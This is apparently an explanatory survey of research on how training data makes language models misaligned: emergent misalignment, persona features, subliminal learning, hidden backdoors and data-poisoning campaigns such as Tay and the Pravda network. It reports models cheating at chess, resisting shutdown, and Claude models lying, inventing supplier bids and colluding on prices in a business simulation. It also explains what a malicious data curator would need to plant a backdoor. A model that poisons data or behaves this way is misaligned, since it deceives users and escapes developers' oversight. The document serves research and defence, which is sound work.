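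James Chua and colleagues trained models on subtly harmful advice. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on medical advice, 40% after legal advice and 51% after security advice. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, the figures were 18%, 5% and 14%. Wang's team found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This fits the idea that intention matters, because a plausible falsehood looks more deliberate than an obvious blunder, which could be incompetence or a joke.

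A curator who wants to cause misalignment this way must control a large part of the fine-tuning data. When Wang's team mixed bad examples with good ones, misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the examples in the insecure-code set were bad, or at least 25% in the medical set. A backdoor can require far less bad data, probably because clean examples never contain its trigger and so don't count against it, whereas every good answer is evidence against the rule "give bad advice".

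### A character from pretraining

One explanation comes from Marks and colleagues' theory of personas. Training on a few thousand treacherous answers may be enough to make the assistant more like one of the villains in its pretraining text. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives much the same explanation. Researchers have looked inside the networks to test it.

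While a language model reads or writes, its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that breaks this list into separate features, many of which people can name. Wang's team looked for features that became stronger after harmful fine-tuning. One, which the team called the "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech. Others respond to sarcastic advice or to descriptions of what not to do.

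A feature that rises along with bad behaviour need not cause it. Researchers test for cause by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity by hand while it answers. If h is the list of numbers and v is the feature's direction, steering replaces h with

h + α × v

where α sets the strength. With only two numbers, an activity of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0), steering at a strength of 2 gives (5, 4). A negative α weakens the feature.

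In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened and weakened individual features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice had made 17 to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. The researchers picked 126 features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaking, manipulation, sarcasm or similar behaviour, and strengthened them one at a time in models fine-tuned only on good advice. Of these features, 25 produced coherent misaligned answers, and the strongest did so 62% of the time. Features picked at random almost never had this effect. Weakening the right feature in a misaligned model reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 1% in the best cases.

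The weakening of a model's usual helpful persona seems to contribute to misalignment, as well as the emergence of a villainous one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found features that had become weaker during the harmful training, and strengthening some of them made the model behave well again. Yet weakening many of these features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Vetter and colleagues similarly found a feature in Meta's Llama model that is associated with text in which the assistant identifies itself as an assistant. Strengthening it cut misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%.

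To look for pretraining text that the villain character might have come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found descriptions of fictional villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and coercive control, and a lot of sarcastic political blogging. The models' real pretraining data is secret, so these documents show only what kind of text could have shaped the features.

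Training on the documents themselves produced little misalignment. Vetter and colleagues turned 1,000 of them into questions and answers, keeping the human wording. At most 4.6% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, and about a third of the answers in the run with that rate were incoherent. When another model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. New answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0% under the same settings. The villainous content evidently contributed, but it had to be written in the form of an assistant's reply. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role more than it creates a new one.

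Human writing can make a model broadly misaligned if it is already in question-and-answer form. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) collected chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. Training on the answers that readers had voted down made models broadly misaligned, and training on the answers readers liked best did so to a lesser degree. Some of the damage therefore probably comes from further training of any kind, which can weaken what a model learned in post-training.

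### Removing the character before it forms

Steering shows that a feature can produce harmful answers, but fine-tuning might produce them in another way. Nadaf tried to address this possibility in the 14-billion-parameter model by having it read the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, any difference in activity had to come from the description of the speaker.

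Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, including code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patterns from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random patterns. The model had a representation of recklessness that was shared across subjects before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice.

The next step was to delete this pattern from the model's activity throughout the harmful fine-tuning. For a single direction v of length 1, deletion replaces h with

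h − (h · v) × v

which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) if v is (1, 0). Without the deletion, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, and with it none were. Deleting a random pattern of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless pattern to the untouched model had the opposite effect. As the strength rose, so did the share of misaligned answers, up to 45.4%.

These results are striking, but they all come from one model. When that model was trained without the pattern, it also failed to learn the bad advice in its training set, so there was nothing to spread to its other behaviour. The deletion may have removed its ability to act as any kind of bad adviser. Deleting the pattern only after training removed just 36% of the misalignment, which suggests that the trained model has other ways of expressing it. Nadaf also took the pattern from a model that had already been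 through post-training, so the experiment cannot show that the pattern formed during pretraining.

### The cheaper rule

A rival explanation relies on the simplicity of rules rather than on characters. A training set of 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice fits both the rule "give bad advice" and the rule "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". Under the description-length formula that Marty and colleagues used, the narrow rule takes more bits to write down and saves none in describing the data, because the set contains no questions about other subjects. The broad rule therefore has the shorter total description however many medical examples the curator adds, as the background rule did with the flowers.

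Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues have argued for a version of this. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises their work, models trained on different narrow datasets shift in nearly the same internal direction, and they learn the broad solution because training finds it more easily than the narrow one. Their evidence includes measures of how efficient and how stable each solution is. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell while they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They hoped some schedule would produce a model that gave bad financial advice but otherwise behaved well. None of the schedules made a meaningful difference, but this is weak support for the argument because they tried only a few kinds of schedule on one dataset.

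The two explanations are compatible. "Give bad advice" may be an easy rule to learn because the model already learned to imitate a reckless adviser in pretraining, and the harmful training only has to strengthen that tendency. The explanations differ on whether the link between bad medical advice and, say, praise for dictators exists before the harmful training starts. The common pattern Nadaf found supports the view that it does, at least in that model.

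### How far the effect reaches

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that narrow harmful training gives a model a generally malicious character. They fine-tuned six open models on narrow harmful datasets and tested them on 822 questions that real users had asked chatbots. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions on which the original model's activity, measured before fine-tuning, was closer to its activity on the training examples. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that ranking the questions by distance exactly reversed their ranking by harm.

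The format of the training examples strongly affected how much misalignment they caused. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, with the same falsehoods inside Python functions, and rewrote insecure code as conversations in which somebody asks for advice. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the conversational ones. Betley and colleagues had already found that their insecure-code models were more harmful when asked to answer in a code format. They had also trained GPT-4o on number sequences, full of numbers such as 666, from a model instructed to be evil. The trained GPT-4o gave harmful answers most often when a question imitated the layout of the training examples.

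Li and colleagues also dispute that there is one common direction of misalignment. In the open model Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Deleting the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while deleting the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. These results are hard to reconcile with a single direction, and they limit how much one can conclude from the agreement between Soligo's models, which were all trained on examples of advice.

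The evidence against the persona explanation is less complete. Li and colleagues instructed ordinary models to behave maliciously and found that, on average, the harm no longer depended on how far a question was from the training data. They take this as a sign that harmful fine-tuning does something other than install an evil persona. But the correlations for their four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the average is weak evidence. A persona also need not be equally active on every question. When a referee asked why misaligned answers were so irregular, Betley and colleagues offered the intuition that each request activates several characters, some good and some bad, and that chance helps decide which one answers. Questions that resemble the training data might activate the bad ones more often.

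Differences in answer length can mislead experimenters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to realign the model after only 40 examples and to prevent the second round of risky advice from misaligning it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

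Because the effect depends on distance, an inspector can use the original model to estimate which questions a suspicious dataset will affect most. This dependence also makes eight fixed questions a poor measure of how dangerous a model has become, since a model that seems safe in conversation may behave much worse when it writes code.

### Fifteen million documents about AI

If a model learns its characters from pretraining text, changing that text should change the characters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this for one character, the AI assistant. Many stories and articles on the web depict AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. A model that learns from them what an AI is like might behave the same way when told that it is an AI.

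The team trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. It trained one on ordinary web text. For another, it used a list of keywords to filter out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. For the other two, it added about 1% of extra documents to the ordinary text. These were written by other language models and showed AI systems facing a high-stakes decision, choosing badly in one model's training data and well in the other's. The team generated nearly 15 million such documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction.

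The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was harmful but tempting for an AI with aims of its own. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI that designed it. The extra documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The team left out the rest to see whether the model would apply what it had learned to new situations.

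| Pretraining text | Harmful choice, situations covered by the extra documents | Harmful choice, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents did not describe. They may work better than filtering because many of them show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, whereas filtering out text about AI leaves the model with no examples of that choice.

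Random guessing would pick the harmful option half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% was only slightly better than chance, and the model trained on text about bad AI was at chance. The fall to 9% is a real change in behaviour, but the multiple-choice test used to measure it closely resembles the added documents. The team had the resources for only one training run for each of the four models.

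All four models then went through the same post-training, with over two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the harmful choice 34% of the time and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time, so most of the advantage remained after post-training. Adding the extra documents only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as much extra text, gave a similar rate after post-training, 15.2% compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout.

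The documents about bad AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, some 13,000 times as much text as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. Yet they raised harmful choices by only six percentage points on the situations they described and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. But Tice and colleagues found that bad documents had a lasting effect when they came late in pretraining. A malicious curator with access to the final stage of pretraining would therefore need less text and do more harm with it.

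Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data did not prevent emergent misalignment when the team fine-tuned the models on harmful data. This would be expected if the harmful characters the models learn are mainly human, because the added documents did not remove the fraudsters and tyrants from the web text.

### Goals or a manner of answering

Emergently misaligned models have not passed the behavioural test for a goal, which is to keep reaching the same result despite obstacles. Their harmful answers include a recommendation to commit murder, a call for AI to rule the world, and dangerous advice to a bored user, and these serve no common purpose. The eight standard questions could not reveal a goal even if there were one, because none of them puts an obstacle in the model's way.

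Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and not directed at a goal. In the *Peer Review File* they mention that their models acted much the same whether they stood to gain or lose points, which is odd for a system pursuing a goal. One referee thought the models had inferred a hidden objective from the training data, but the researchers strongly disagreed. Another was struck by answers that expressed pleasure in human suffering for its own sake, since most writing about dangerous AI imagines harm as a means to some other end. The researchers agreed that this was interesting but did not think anyone could say much yet about such models' motives. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that vague concepts and fragile datasets lead researchers studying deception, emergent misalignment and similar topics to read too much into what models do.

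The pretraining study comes a little closer to testing for goals, because its harmful options include avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, which would help with almost any aim. But the models only chose between two given answers. Tice and colleagues say that they measured inclinations, not the ability to act on them, and that models of this size could not manage the longer tasks a better test would need.

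"Disposition" is a fairer word for what the fine-tuned models acquired. They behave badly on many unrelated subjects, though inconsistently, and they do so more on subjects close to their training data. A bad disposition can do damage without a goal, especially in an agent that acts on its own answers. Wang's team also trained models to cheat on real programming tasks. Those models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

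This is roughly what Pope's view of training predicts, since a few thousand examples were enough to bring out a stock villain who flatters dictators and gives reckless advice. That might satisfy someone who only wants to cause damage, provided that nobody tested the model first or that the behaviour waited for a trigger. But a model that answers innocent questions with talk of enslaving humanity would be of little use to someone trying to steal from a particular bank account.

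## Harmful effects from data that looks harmless, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have produced training sets that teach harmful behaviour through individually harmless examples, some of which have no visible connection with that behaviour. Having people read the training set and remove whatever looks harmful could have caught the insecure code and the reckless kayaking advice, but it would not catch these examples.

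### A love of wolves in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They gave a model a hidden instruction to love a particular animal and think about it all the time, then asked it to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They kept only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators.

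Researchers call this model the teacher. The student is another copy of it without the hidden instruction. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the number sequences and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning, and in up to 50.4% after fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves.

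Cloud's team found that traits could also pass through code and written reasoning, and that misalignment could pass in the same way as a preference for a particular animal. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that a student model could become misaligned even if its training data contained no misaligned answers.

The teacher's choice and ordering of numbers carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research finding that most of the signal is at a few places where teachers with different traits would have continued differently. Hiding those places from the student during training mostly stops the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers also mostly stops it. A person inspecting the data can't detect the signal, because the numbers have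 no visible connection to a trait such as a preference for wolves.

### Why the student has to start as a copy of the teacher

Cloud's team found that a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then had it answer ordinary, unrelated questions. Training a Qwen student on 11,000 of these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student built on Nemotron, a model from another developer, scored 9.5%, about the same as without the training.

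Cloud's team also gave a mathematical argument for why this happens. A model with only two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0, can illustrate it. Suppose the model's liking for owls is a + b and the number it writes is 2a + b. Training the teacher to like owls moves both parameters to 1, so the teacher now writes 3. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and learns only to write 3. Because the number depends twice as strongly on a as on b, a training step might move a to 0.6 and b to 0.3. The student now writes 1.5, and its liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.9, although nobody trained it on owls.

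The parameters have different effects in a different model. If that model's liking for owls were a − 2b, the same step would leave the liking at 0.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J describe how strongly each parameter affects the outputs that the student copies. Teacher and student then differ by about JΔ in those outputs, and a small training step moves the student's parameters by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is a multiple of

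‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the copied outputs are about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on them.

This covers one small step from a shared starting point, while real training takes many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that later steps may not continue in the same direction. A teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change.

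*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud's team also demonstrated the effect in an image classifier. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. It also had extra outputs that nobody trained, but these changed anyway because they shared most of the network with the digit outputs. The student, which began with the same parameters, learned to reproduce the extra outputs on images of random noise. It picked up some of the teacher's ability to read digits without having seen a digit or a label. A flower recogniser could presumably learn to call yellow roses daisies in the same way, from images that contain no flowers.

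In language models, the student seems to copy a shift in the teacher's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the instruction to love an animal changed the teacher's activity on average. When they removed this change while the teacher was writing its numbers, students learned almost none of the preference. When they left it in, the students' activity shifted in much the same direction during training. The researchers could also predict which preferences students would learn. For four of the 16 animals they tried in Qwen, including giraffes and frogs, adding the shift to the original model's activity did not make it favour the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

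### What a malicious teacher could hide

Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on traits that would matter more to an attacker than a harmless preference for wolves. One teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student trained on 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names and no French. Afterwards the student responded in French to 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and to none of the others, so it had learned part of the backdoor.

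Another teacher cheated at a chess game it could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the positions of the pieces. A student trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Numbers from teachers that did not cheat did not have this effect.

In both experiments, the student received the teacher's text and, at each step, the probabilities that the teacher gave to the 32 most likely continuations. A company that trains a small model to imitate its large one can supply these probabilities, but a stranger who publishes a dataset normally supplies only text. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the French experiment with text alone, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before it fell to 8.5%.

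Subliminal learning is also hard for an attacker to control. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. The attacker must also know which model the victim will train, as in the attack by Shafahi and colleagues that used poisoned dog photographs.

The method of fine-tuning matters a good deal too. Most of these experiments used a cheap method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of parameters, the new table is

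W₀ + (α / r) × BA

where B and A are two thin tables, r is their width and α sets the strength of the addition. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with a width of 8 adjusts 16,000. Nief and colleagues found that the preference was strongest at a medium width and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA.

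Even with LoRA, the preference often depended on the introduction before the user's question. Nief and colleagues trained one student with an introduction they used to tell it that it was ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when they tested it with the same introduction, but in 0.9% when they told it that it was Qwen. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to change a model's general character. But the introduction also worked much like a trigger, so a developer who tested the model with one introduction and released it with another could have missed the preference.

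### Old bird names and a dictator's favourite composer

Nobody can see a preference for wolves in a list of numbers, but in other experiments people can read the examples and their effect is still hard to foresee. Jan Betley and a partly different group of colleagues published several such experiments in December 2025, under the name "weird generalization". Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reprints their summary. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century even on subjects unrelated to birds, for example citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

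A bird expert who checked this training set would have noticed that the names were old, and might have corrected them or let them pass as a harmless quirk. It is much less obvious that training on them would lead the model to mention the telegraph, but this is consistent with the personas that Marks and colleagues describe. The web contains plenty of text by people who lived in the 19th century and used its names for birds, but hardly any by modern people who write as if they lived in the 19th century only when the subject is birds. "Write like someone from the 19th century" may therefore be easier for the model to learn than "use old names for birds and be modern about everything else".

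The same group used this tendency to plant a harmful persona. They collected 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each fact is harmless and fits many other people. A model fine-tuned on these facts took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A reviewer who checked the facts one at a time would have had no reason to remove any of them, but would have had a much better chance of spotting the problem by reading all 90 together and asking whom they described. This makes the set easier to catch than the number sequences.

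A third training set was harder to recognise as harmful, even when examined as a whole, because it showed only good behaviour. It taught a model the kindly goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. In the first *Terminator* film, set in 1984, a robot of the same type is a killer. When the researchers told the trained model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals. The fine-tuning data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so the model had to connect them using what it already knew. To find the harmful behaviour, a tester would have had to think of the first film and try the date.

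Harmless examples can also mislead a model when they don't evoke a famous character. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, then tested the models in settings where the same behaviour would be wrong. The rate of misaligned answers on questions of gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. A malicious curator could exploit this weakness by supplying examples from only one setting.

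### How well experts predict the effect

These cases are easy to explain once the result is known, but that is little evidence that anyone could have predicted them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such effects can be predicted. They built 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that make a model show one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. Many of the datasets look like ordinary training material. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

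The researchers chose 64 of these datasets, some more surprising than others, and showed them to 25 machine-learning researchers. For each dataset, participants saw ten examples, could open the rest, and had to pick the behaviour it would produce from the list of eight. Four participants chose the wrong behaviour for a dataset that showed it openly, so the researchers excluded them. The other 21 made 168 predictions, spending a median of 2.6 minutes on each.

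Many datasets produced several behaviours, so Ye and colleagues accepted any behaviour that a dataset caused as a correct answer. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, or in 84 cases. The participants were right 63% of the time, or in about 106 cases. The best-performing language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time.

That 86% owes a lot to one answer. About 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually chose this when it missed the intended behaviour. Anybody who had given that answer every time would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the human experts. The stricter score, which accepts only the behaviour that each dataset was built to produce, is therefore more informative:

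| | Any behaviour the dataset caused | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The model still does much better than the people on the stricter score. Its success shows that the examples contain readable clues, which most experts missed in the time they took. Experts who said they were confident were right more often, so they had some idea of when they were guessing.

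Yudkowsky and Davis disagreed about whether the outcome of training is predictable. This study comes close to testing that disagreement, and its results partly support both views. The effects follow regularities that a good predictor can use, but professional model trainers can barely use them yet. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) also suggests that the effects can be predicted to some extent. Without access to the models, its forecaster did well above chance at predicting whether a given dataset would make a given model worse in a given respect, across 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

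The study used datasets built to be hard to read, which made the participants' job harder than most inspectors'. But the participants knew that every dataset had a side effect, and they had a list of eight to choose from. A developer inspecting a new dataset doesn't know whether it has a side effect, or whether to look for one related to distress, dishonesty, the 19th century or something else.

### Business training that made a Claude model less honest

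Ye and colleagues cite an accidental case from a released product, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, part of Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on resisting hostile AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left it out of Opus 4.8.

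The change also made the model worse at running a simulated business. Anthropic reports results from Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Opus 4.8 no longer showed the earlier misconduct, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

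Anthropic wrote only that the training in commerce "contributed" to the model's dishonesty, and did not say how much. The company did not publish the training material, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful reader would have seen the problem. It refers to "training environments", which suggests that the model practised tasks and received rewards. If so, the dishonesty may have come from what the rewards encouraged.

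Models with a different training history have also behaved badly in this simulation. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which came before Opus 4.7, avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, made a record average of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. Business training is therefore very unlikely to be the only cause, and dishonesty may help a model pursue profit however it learned to do business.

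Even on a cautious reading, the case shows that a developer can accidentally make its own model less honest while trying to improve it. An inspector looking for signs of bad intent in a dataset would miss such an accident, and could also miss a malicious curator who had supplied 90 harmless facts. Asking who chose the data, and why, can help decide how closely to check it, but only its effect on the model shows whether the data is safe.

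### From small experiments to ordinary training

Most of the evidence comes from small models, short training runs and data designed to have an effect. Ye and colleagues found all their datasets by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then tried each dataset on five other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The effects often carried over, with 72% of the datasets raising the intended behaviour in all five models. Among the datasets that had fooled every automated judge, the share was lower, at 53%.

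The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the same model on the same data again. They trained each model on only one dataset of about 150 examples, whereas a commercial developer would mix such a dataset into a far larger collection. In experiments by Wang's team at OpenAI, broad misalignment appeared only when at least a quarter of the examples were bad. If surprising datasets behave similarly, most would have little effect in a large mixture. The business training suggests that some effects survive at full scale, though Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of the total training it made up.

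When a company adapts an existing model to its own needs, conditions are closer to those of the experiments, because the dataset is typically small and LoRA is a common way to save money. Data written for an innocent purpose can have side effects here too. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined versions of two open models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on tasks that were not necessarily harmful. The fine-tuned models had become riskier on average in many categories of behaviour but had improved in others. The size of the change varied so much that the study recommends testing each model separately in each category.

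Subliminal learning could matter most inside the large developers. They often train new models on text from older ones, and Anthropic lists data generated by other models among the sources for Opus 4.8. Subliminal learning needs a student that starts from its teacher's parameters, and developers have a reason to train one because such a student often learns better. They can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities, which made the transfer much stronger in the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues. But a developer that trains all the parameters may see no effect, if the results of Nief and Blank hold for larger models. Dubiński and colleagues did not test training at the scale of large developers, and they leave open whether the larger and more varied data would weaken or strengthen the transfer.

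## Who has tried to corrupt training data, 2016 to 2026

Researchers made nearly all the harmful training sets described so far, to learn what such data could do. Other people have tried to corrupt AI systems for politics, profit, protest or amusement. What they published is usually clear, but it is much harder to show that a model was trained on it and behaved differently as a result.

### Tay and the "repeat after me" command

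On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, some of them racist, sexist or in praise of Nazis, before Microsoft took it offline. People still cite it as an example of an AI that internet trolls taught to produce hateful messages.

Microsoft's first statement supported that account. The company said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016). Two days after the launch, Microsoft instead blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it did not name (*Learning from Tay's introduction*, 2016).

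The vulnerability was probably a command that let anyone dictate Tay's next message by typing "repeat after me", which required no learning by the chatbot. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, examined tens of thousands of tweets and found that almost all the offensive ones had been dictated this way. The post also cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who concluded that Tay used rules from an old open-source chatbot program and that Microsoft had forgotten to remove the one for repeating messages.

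Tay also wrote some offensive replies that trolls had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". A 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, treats this as a sign that Tay had picked up the trolls' language and was using it unprompted. That is possible, but Tay could also have learned to combine such words before its release. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Microsoft trained it on material by professional comedians and on what the company described only as "public data". Nobody outside Microsoft can check which explanation is right.

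The trolls got the offensive tweets they wanted from Tay, but there is little evidence that they did it by changing what Tay had learned, and even less that Tay had a harmful disposition. New America points out that headlines about a neo-Nazi chatbot implied a more coherent ideology than Tay ever showed.

### False text that a chatbot looks up

Since Tay, chatbots have acquired another weakness that is easily mistaken for bad training. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) describe how recent chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short: they search the web for documents that match a question, add them to the prompt and base the answer on them. A false web page can therefore change an answer without changing the model's parameters. The error disappears if the page does, whereas false text in a training set can keep affecting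 answers after the page has gone, even when the chatbot doesn't search.

The security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters. The page ranked the journalist first in a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and other chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the claim from the web rather than learning it in training, because developers take far longer than a day to collect data, train a large model and release it.

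Businesses and governments have both noticed the opportunity to influence AI systems. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide sellers were spamming a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence what AI systems recommend. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The column warns that such text ends up in training data, where its source can no longer be traced, but gives no evidence that this site's text did.

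### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Pravda network, around 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and attract few readers, the group suspected that they were really meant for the software that collects text for AI companies, which is a reasonable but unproven guess about the motive.

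A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues then tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Those references tended to appear in answers about subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available information rather than successful manipulation.

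The two tests used different questions and chatbots, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither shows that the network changed a model. Some answers in NewsGuard's test linked to Pravda articles, which suggests the chatbots found those articles through web search. A better test would ask the same models the questions with web search switched off, and compare their answers with those of models trained before the network grew.

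The network publishes enough that it could plausibly affect training. If its articles average 500 tokens, which is a reasonable guess, a year's output is 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of a 15-trillion-token training set. However, much of it is repeated text, which developers try to remove. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used about eight times that share to plant false beliefs that survived post-training. Any effect from the network would most likely be similar, with models giving wrong answers about particular events.

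### Sabotage as protest

The people behind Poison Fountain say openly that they want to damage AI. Their project, which began in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, follow the links and receive a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

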